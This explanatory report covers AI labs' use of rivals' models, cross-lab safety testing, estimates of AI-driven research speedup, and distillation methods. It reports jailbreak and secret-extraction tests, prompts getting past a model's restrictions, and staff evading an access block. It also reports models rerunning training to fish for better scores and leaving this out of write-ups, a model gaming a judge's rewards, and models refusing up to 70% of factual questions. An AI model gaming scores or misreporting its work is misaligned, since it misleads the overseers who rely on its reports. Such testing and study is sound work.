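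In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it worried about accelerating other developers. Two months later, it promised more computing power to a tool owned by one of those developers, SpaceX. This is hard to explain if Anthropic based its decision on the risk from a particular customer, because SpaceX's AI division had reportedly trained on Claude for months and evaded a block.

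Commercial interests explain it better. By then Anthropic was renting computing power from SpaceX. Willison notes that it had taken the Colossus 1 data centre and later booked capacity in the larger Colossus 2. SpaceX, the owner of a coding tool, was therefore supplying some of the computing power whose scarcity had been one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping another such tool in 2025. Cursor was also a very large business, with revenue of $608 million between the purchase and the end of September, according to 凤凰网. A supplier that stopped serving Cursor would have lost its share of those sales to competitors.

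A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic no longer needed to choose its customers so carefully. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block requests about frontier model development no matter who makes them, so they should stop an xAI engineer who asks in Grok Build for help with a large training run. But they would not stop SpaceX from keeping Claude's answers to the millions of ordinary programming requests they let through.

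## Anthropic ends OpenAI's access to Claude

On 29 July 2025, days before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its contract. It had earlier cut most of Windsurf's access because OpenAI, a rival, might buy the company. WIRED first reported OpenAI's loss of access on 1 August, and its report, including brief statements from the two companies, is still the main public account.

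### What OpenAI's staff did with Claude

WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API instead of using the chat window. This let OpenAI compare Claude with its own models at coding and creative writing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI also tested how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

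Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been "using our coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5", which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". The tool was Claude Code, which can read and change a programmer's files and run the code. Anthropic relied on its clause against building a competing product, which covers more than training. In his statement, Nulty did not accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers.

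Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, since its own API remained open to Anthropic. In the remarks WIRED quoted, she did not say whether OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code in their work.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the two uses. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, wrote that OpenAI used the API to benchmark its progress, not to work on its own code, a claim that goes further than Wong's quoted words. VentureBeat later described the benchmarking itself as the violation, although Anthropic had said it accepts benchmarking.

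The two uses can also be hard to separate. Suppose an OpenAI engineer gives Claude Code a real bug to fix, to see whether it does better than Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The engineer has benchmarked a competitor's product and also used it to fix the bug. Scoring several models on a fixed set of test questions is easier to defend, because the answers need not go into anything the company builds.

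### The exception for benchmarking and safety testing

Anthropic said that its API would stay open for benchmarking and safety tests, which it also considered normal in the industry. Crouse took this to mean that OpenAI would keep such access, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. The uncertainty matters because the exception comes from a statement to the press, and Anthropic's contract lets it approve exceptions but gives competitors no right to them.

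OpenAI continued to test Claude after the cut-off. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study from that autumn, measures how well models do work from a range of professions, such as preparing documents. Experts from each field compared pairs of results, and OpenAI tried to hide which model or person had produced them. The best of the seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released a week after ending OpenAI's access. Its work matched or beat the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI collected Claude's answers through the ordinary user interface, explaining that it wanted features such as file creation. This method let OpenAI benchmark Claude regardless of its API access, at least on a small test.

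### Why rivals test each other's models

A developer tends to fix the faults that its own tests reveal, so good results on those tests may be poor evidence that a model lacks faults the developer never thought to look for. A rival has different tests, expert staff and no reason to overlook the model's faults.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published the results on 27 August, four weeks after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the same kind of access that Anthropic revoked. The tests seem to have taken place before the cut-off, since OpenAI says it launched GPT-5 after the work.

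The companies also relaxed some of their models' external safeguards. These safeguards can block a dangerous request before the model answers it, which prevents testers from seeing how the model itself would respond. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so a rival that wants to test a model without them needs the provider's help as well as its permission.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model's instructions contained a secret password and the tester tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for an acrostic poem that spelled out the password, and Opus 4 wrote one that spelled "mushroom" instead. Both Claude models got perfect scores on this test, as did OpenAI's o3. Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%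 of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers. A company that tested only its own models might not realise how unusual its balance between caution and usefulness was.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with simulated misuse more often than o3 did, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI replied that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. It found Anthropic's tests of unusual situations, such as whether a model would become a whistleblower, more novel.

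The comparison was not entirely fair to either side. For one test, OpenAI took sequences of prompts that people had devised to defeat particular OpenAI models and replayed them to Claude. Claude beat o3, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can also test models. OpenAI says they are particularly valuable for developing common testing tools, and giving them deep access is safer because they don't sell a competing model. But developers have tests and experience that outsiders lack, so there is still a good case for rivals testing each other's models.

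A rival that tests a developer's model can also harm the developer with what it finds. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Sherwood News, that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and government officials had prompted the order. Amazon's researchers said that particular prompts had got past some of Fable 5's security restrictions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Anthropic played down the flaw and said that the same technique could affect other companies' models. If the flaw was serious, Amazon's testing benefited the public, but other developers may now be more hesitant to help a competitor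 look for faults.

### How much the access helped OpenAI

Neither company put a figure on what OpenAI gained from Claude, but the engineering help was probably modest. Claude Code had existed only since early 2025, so OpenAI's staff had used it for a few months at most. OpenAI had also released its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, according to its study *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). By losing access to Claude, OpenAI lost only the difference between Claude and the next best tool it could use. That difference can't have been very large, since OpenAI had Codex and some of the world's best models.

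It was probably not zero either. Some of OpenAI's engineers chose Claude Code when they could have used Codex for free, so they presumably found it better for some tasks. Claude Code led in programming at the time, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to overtake it. But Anthropic had an interest in making the tool sound indispensable. Nulty called it "the go-to choice for coders everywhere", while VentureBeat says it was a niche product for much of 2025.

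OpenAI may have gained more from benchmarking Claude than from using it for coding. If the comparisons showed that GPT-5 was weaker than Claude at a certain kind of task, OpenAI could work on that weakness before the launch. Anthropic may therefore have objected to the coding but made an exception for the use that helped OpenAI more. Anthropic could reasonably defend this choice, because benchmarking also helps the public learn what models can do and which are safe, while private help with a rival's code benefits only the rival.

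The cut-off came too late to slow GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. Any longer-term effect is hard to detect. According to The Next Web's report on an OpenAI study, about 40% of OpenAI's employees used Codex that August, and nearly 98% did by mid-2026. The 40% includes lawyers and other office staff, so the share among engineers was probably higher. The loss of Claude might explain a little of the rise, but Codex use was also growing quickly outside the company, where Claude was still available. Now that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses the company's own agent, another ban would probably matter even less.

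The OpenAI case is therefore weak evidence that customer access speeds up a rival's research. It shows that a leading developer's engineers wanted a competitor's model, but not that the model got them to GPT-5 any sooner. The xAI case is stronger, because xAI's own models were worse at coding and its co-founder expected productivity to fall without Claude. In April 2026, three months after Anthropic blocked xAI, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff had been coding with Claude instead of Grok. This fits The Information's report that engineers got around the block with personal accounts. Rivals that need the model have the most reason to evade such a ban, which has the least effect on those that don't need it.

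### Rivals' coding tools at other laboratories

Neither company appears to have announced that OpenAI has regained general access to Claude. Other rival developers have used Claude on a much larger scale. Customers themselves set most of the limits reported in 2026.

Thousands of Microsoft's developers used Claude Code until May 2026, when the company began cancelling most of their licences and moving the developers to its own tool, GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft said it wanted to consolidate its tools, but sources also pointed to savings before the end of the financial year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, took the decision as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees who use it. Microsoft's engineers could still use Claude inside Copilot CLI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft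 may discontinue Claude Code internally*. The change mainly gave Microsoft control of the software its engineers use to send requests to Claude and receive its answers.

Meta is building a coding tool called MetaCode to replace Claude Code and Codex, and its engineers use both while they build it. In June 2026 The Information reported that Meta had strictly limited use of the two tools in its applied AI engineering division. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output could get into Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

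This could easily happen by accident. If a Meta engineer has Claude Code write part of a program, and Meta later trains a model on its internal code, the model learns partly from Claude, but Anthropic would have seen only ordinary coding. Any developer that lets its staff use a rival's coding tool has this problem unless it tracks which code the tool wrote. The memo also suggests that contract terms can influence a large company even when the provider is unlikely to detect a breach, since Meta depends on the suppliers it might offend.

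Meta has few suppliers to choose from. Google has capped Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots because of a capacity shortage, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that by October both companies wanted their employees to stop using Claude, as part of a wider effort to rely less on other companies' AI.

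Google, by contrast, expanded its employees' access to Claude in 2026. In April it still barred most of them from Claude Code and Codex, officially for security reasons, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. Some teams at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, were exempt, including people who worked on Gemini. In September Google opened Claude Opus 5 to engineers across the company, with a quota for each user and Gemini still the default (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*). IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026) reported that Google's models still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's at coding, and that some staff were frustrated that managers pressed them to use AI while withholding the better tools. Amazon had begun to allow Claude and Codex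 earlier in the year.

Anthropic's standard clause would forbid Google's engineers to use Claude to build Gemini, just as it forbade OpenAI's engineers to use Claude to build GPT-5. Anthropic has presumably approved Google's use, since Google announced earlier in 2026 that it planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. As with Cursor, business interests seem to have outweighed any worry about speeding up a competitor. Google has weaker coding models than Anthropic and the computing power to test whatever its engineers build, so it probably has more to gain from Claude than OpenAI had in 2025.

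## How much released models speed up AI research

Nobody appears to have measured how much faster a laboratory works once it buys access to a rival's model. The closest evidence comes from experiments on programmers, tests of models solving research problems alone, and estimates of Anthropic's own speedup. The results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a thirteenfold gain, mostly because the measures differ.

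### Gains in programming

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the best-known experiment from February to June 2025 and later reported on it together with a follow-up experiment (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

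That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of the keenest AI users from taking part.

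People's estimates of their own gains are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The speed and value estimates differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project hardly needs one.

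Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven survey respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026) also used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate the time savings of seven of its technical staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

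The experiment closest to a rival's situation is a small pilot from November, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

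The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show the total gain from using a model. But a rival laboratory already has its own model and needs to know how much better the one on sale is. If its model was about as good as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best in February, buying access to Fable 5 in June could have cut its engineers' time on similar work by nearly half. One task in a pilot is weak evidence, though, and this task had a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

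### Gains in research ideas

Models do much worse when they have to come up with ideas themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

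On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's working described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A laboratory that delegates research to such a model has to check everything, which uses up some of the time saved by delegating.

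Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they too fell short of the original result. This finding is arguably more relevant to a follower, which can often read about a method in a paper but needs help making it work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less structured task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of API credit and separate credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

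They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed a human to fix only one software bug. Nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The agents lacked judgement. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They left more than half of their API credit unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

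Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. It is also unclear how much these failures matter to a commercial laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score, which models are already good at. The agents in both tests also worked alone, whereas a laboratory has researchers who can choose the question, notice a dead end and throw out a bad result. Together they could be much more productive than either test suggests, with the agent doing the engineering and the researchers supplying the judgement.

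### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them, or 40%, writing code. A model that doubles her coding speed cuts those 16 hours to eight. The same week's work now takes 32 hours, so her research as a whole runs 1.25 times as fast. If the model made coding instantaneous, she would still need the other 24 hours, and the gain could never exceed 1.67 times. (The 40% is only an illustration. An engineer who codes all day would gain more.)

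Counts of code are therefore a poor measure of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In the example above, even instant coding would let the researcher finish only 1.67 times as many projects, which would need 1.67 times as much code. An eightfold increase suggests either that people now choose projects that need more code or that much of the extra code adds little. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

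Making researchers more productive does not speed up a laboratory's model development by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. If the laboratory's chips are already in constant use, a researcher who finishes her code two days earlier only joins the queue for them two days earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of this limit that treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important to finding better training methods. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of discovery in this model rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour.

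In that model, the researcher's 25% gain speeds up the discovery of better methods by about 12%. Progress also comes from larger training runs, and a purchased model does not supply the chips for those. If better methods and larger runs each contribute half of the progress, the laboratory's models improve only about 6% faster.

Real laboratories may do better than this, because AI can also help them use computing power more efficiently. The people in METR's pilot were making a training script faster, which frees chips for other work, and using a model to find a bug before a run starts can save days of computing. Chips are also not always the constraint. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

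### Estimates for a whole laboratory

Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up from AI rose during 2026. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version stated this with less certainty, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's autumn system cards estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku.

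Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. The main calculation used a composite of many benchmarks and gave a speedup of 1.9 times. However, Brinsa reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted about equally well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

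Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This may be compatible with METR's figure. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, calculates that labour would have to speed up four to nine times to double the overall rate of progress, and perhaps ten times now that the easy discoveries have been made. But the match depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

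It is also hard to tell how far these figures apply to a customer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. This may be because the rest of the industry has sped up less, or only because outsiders can't see its unreleased models. OpenAI reported that the amount of text its models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder, but this measures how much researchers use the model rather than how much they achieve.

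Anthropic's staff also have things that customers can't buy, including a model known publicly only as "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appears stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of progress on the composite benchmark. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The gap between the best internal model and the best model on sale may therefore be larger for research than it is on general benchmarks.

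Knowing how to organise research around AI may matter too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. If Anthropic's reason is sincere, its speed-up comes partly from this know-how, which rivals don't get through API access.

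### What happens to an eight-month lead

In a hypothetical case, two laboratories would improve at the same pace without AI, and the follower is eight months behind the leader. One month of progress is the amount either laboratory would improve in a month without AI.

If a model makes overall progress 25% faster and only the follower uses it, the follower gains a quarter of a month on the leader every month and closes an eight-month gap in 32 months. This would require the leader to sell its best model to others without using it itself. Jeremy Howard proposed roughly this, but no leading laboratory is doing it.

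If both laboratories speed up by 25%, the gap stays at eight months of progress at the original pace. The follower now makes that much progress in 6.4 calendar months, so the leader's lead shrinks in calendar time even though the follower has not gained on it.

In a more realistic case, the leader uses a better, unreleased model and speeds up by 50%, while the follower buys the released one and speeds up by 25%. The lead time drops to 6.4 months at first, but the leader is now progressing faster, so after eight months the lead time is back to eight months and still growing.

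| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of progress | Lead time after a year, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 14 | 14 |

In the last two rows, the follower that buys access is further behind the leader after a year than when it started, but 5.2 months closer than it would have been without access. A rival can therefore gain a lot from a leader's model even while falling further behind, so a widening gap doesn't prove that selling access was harmless.

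The example assumes that each pace stays constant, that progress fits on a single scale, that access never stops and that the follower learns nothing else from the leader. A follower can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff or train on its model's answers, all of which would shorten the lead. On the other hand, if AI-assisted research produces better AI researchers, the leader will benefit from each improvement first and its pace will keep rising.

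The most optimistic assumption is the 25%. It refers to the improvement of the laboratory's models, and the researcher who coded twice as fast produced a gain of only about 6% on that measure. At 6%, a follower would take about 11 years to catch up with a leader that used no AI. To reach 25% under the same assumptions, the follower's researchers would have to work 2.25 times as fast. Someone who codes 40% of the time could not work that fast even if coding were instant, so a purchased model would also have to help with the rest of the research or save a lot of computing power.

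### Which rivals gain most

OpenAI probably lost little when Anthropic ended its access to Claude, because it had comparable models of its own. A company whose best model is several months behind could see something like the 1.8-fold gain in METR's pilot, at least on well-defined engineering tasks.

To benefit from released models, a developer that is behind needs experienced researchers to direct and check them, because the models still choose research directions badly and sometimes misreport their results. It also needs enough chips for the experiments and the final training run.

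Rivals that have staff and computing power but no comparable model therefore have the most to gain. xAI fit this description in January 2026, and Google fits it in part. Alibaba, whose staff reportedly used Claude in their research, may fit it too.

For such a company, the benefit should shrink as its own models catch up. It could shrink sooner if the provider blocks the most valuable requests, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable 5, or doesn't release its best research models.

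## How training on another model's answers works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In its original form, distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. An API customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher picked, so a rival developer has to use the cruder method of training on the teacher's answers.

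### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large, slow network into a small, fast one. They realised that the probabilities the large network gives to wrong answers contain information that an ordinary label doesn't. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, the network may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot".

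A network first gives each option *i* a score, *z*, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones become large enough to affect training. The developer calculates the teacher's probabilities, *p*, and the student's, *q*, at the same raised temperature, and then adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

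$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. When Hinton and colleagues knew the right answer, they also trained the student to predict it, but gave that part of the loss less weight.

Suppose the teacher has to continue "The cat sat on the" with one of three words. It gives "mat" a score of 5, "sofa" 3 and "moon" 0. These scores become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6% at a temperature of 1, and 69%, 25% and 6% at a temperature of 2. An untrained student gives each word 33%. Its loss, without the factor *T*², is 1.10, and matching the teacher perfectly would reduce that to 0.77.

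Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. The score for "mat" rises, the score for "sofa" falls a little, and the score for "moon" falls about three and a half times as much. The student therefore learns from a single example that "sofa" is more likely than "moon", whereas training on only the correct word, "mat", would lower both scores equally.

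Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from the probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

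### Learning from text alone

An API returns mostly text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists next-token probabilities, training data and the model's design as information that API users can't see. A rival therefore uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student on prompts paired with the teacher's answers and makes each token of those answers more probable.

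The text still contains information about the probabilities. If a rival asked the teacher to continue the sentence about the cat 1,000 times, it would get "mat" about 876 times, "sofa" 118 times and "moon" six times. Training on all 1,000 answers would have the same effect, on average, as matching the probabilities at a temperature of 1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for whole answers, assuming that the teacher samples from its unaltered probabilities. In practice a rival collects one or a few answers for each prompt, so it gets a noisy estimate of the probabilities and needs more examples.

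Any student can train on a teacher's text, but a teacher's probabilities are hard to line up with a student's when the two models divide text into different tokens, as different companies' models often do. *ActionOPD* (2026) describes a method for agents, models that act through software tools, in which the student learns the teacher's decisions instead of its exact tokens. The method raised the average scores of small models from Alibaba's Qwen family by 3.3 to 6.9 points on four agent benchmarks that were not part of the training. One of the teachers was a DeepSeek model.

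### The steps of a modern pipeline

A developer starts by choosing prompts, which largely determine what the student model will learn. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. A developer with too few prompts can have a model write more. Gudibande and colleagues took ten factual questions with answers from an existing dataset, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones, which gave them 6,000 new examples. For another dataset, they collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so they didn't need OpenAI's API.

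The next step is to collect the teacher's answers, ideally with its reasoning traces. Jiang trained one student on full solutions and another on solutions without the working. The first solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems and the second only 31.4%. Part of the gap may be because the second student learned to skip its own working. Removing the explanations made no difference on programming problems, probably because a program already shows how it solves the problem. Leading providers now return only a summary of the reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

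Then the developer filters the answers. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution, run a program against tests, or ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Filtering costs little compared with training, and it helps keep the student from learning the teacher's mistakes.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the student to imitate good answers, but it doesn't expose the student to the consequences of its own mistakes. This is a particular problem in long tasks, where an early mistake can lead to a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover.

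Some newer methods therefore let the student make its own attempts. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student can consult a teacher, but only through text, and training uses the teacher's advice to score the student's attempts. After training, the student scored 59.8 without the teacher's help, compared with 55.4 for a student that imitated the teacher's responses and 47.5 for one that could consult the teacher but had no distillation step.

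The last main step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the version that DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question.

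Earlier distillation helps reinforcement learning most on problems the student rarely solves. A student that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. The student is still poor at the problem, but it now produces correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

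Developers can repeat these steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained first on a few thousand worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used that model to generate more answers, kept the good ones for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues expect a rival to use a purchased model's answers in place of the early examples or alongside them.

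### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning data

A teacher can also help when the student isn't trained on its answers. For open-ended requests, such as a request for a letter of complaint, no program can check whether the result is good. For these requests, developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is, and this takes many graded answers.

DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, to judge each pair of answers four times, shuffling the order so that V3 wouldn't favour whichever came first. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A rival could use a purchased model as the judge, and would need only a score from each request, not a long answer.

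A student can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, for example, the student may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. DeepSeek noticed that too much training on rewards from a judge led the model to game them, so it used these rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

Rivals can also have a purchased model write practice problems and the tests that check the solutions. Gudibande and colleagues note that developers already used large models to find mislabelled examples in their data. The teacher's own ability limits these jobs less than it limits imitation, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A teacher that can write a reliable test for a hard program may help train a student that writes the program better than the teacher can.

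### How much ability transfers

Gudibande and colleagues tested a common belief in 2023 that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by imitating it. They trained models of up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on a test of factual questions, that model's score fell from 20 before this training to 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

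The imitation model mostly copied ChatGPT's style. Before training on ChatGPT's answers, it wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, it gave a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong. The raters were not experts and often missed such errors.

Narrow imitation worked much better even then. Training on the 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had helped to write raised the same model's score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows, so a developer gains more from a better base model than from more imitation.

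DeepSeek's results in January 2025 made distillation look far more powerful. The company generated 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to fine-tune smaller open models, without any reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Even a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9%, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

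These results fit the earlier ones better than they seem to, because by 2025 the base models were stronger, the training examples showed every step of the reasoning, and the tests covered the same kinds of problem as those examples. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it had the complete reasoning traces, which customers of the leading US companies do not get.

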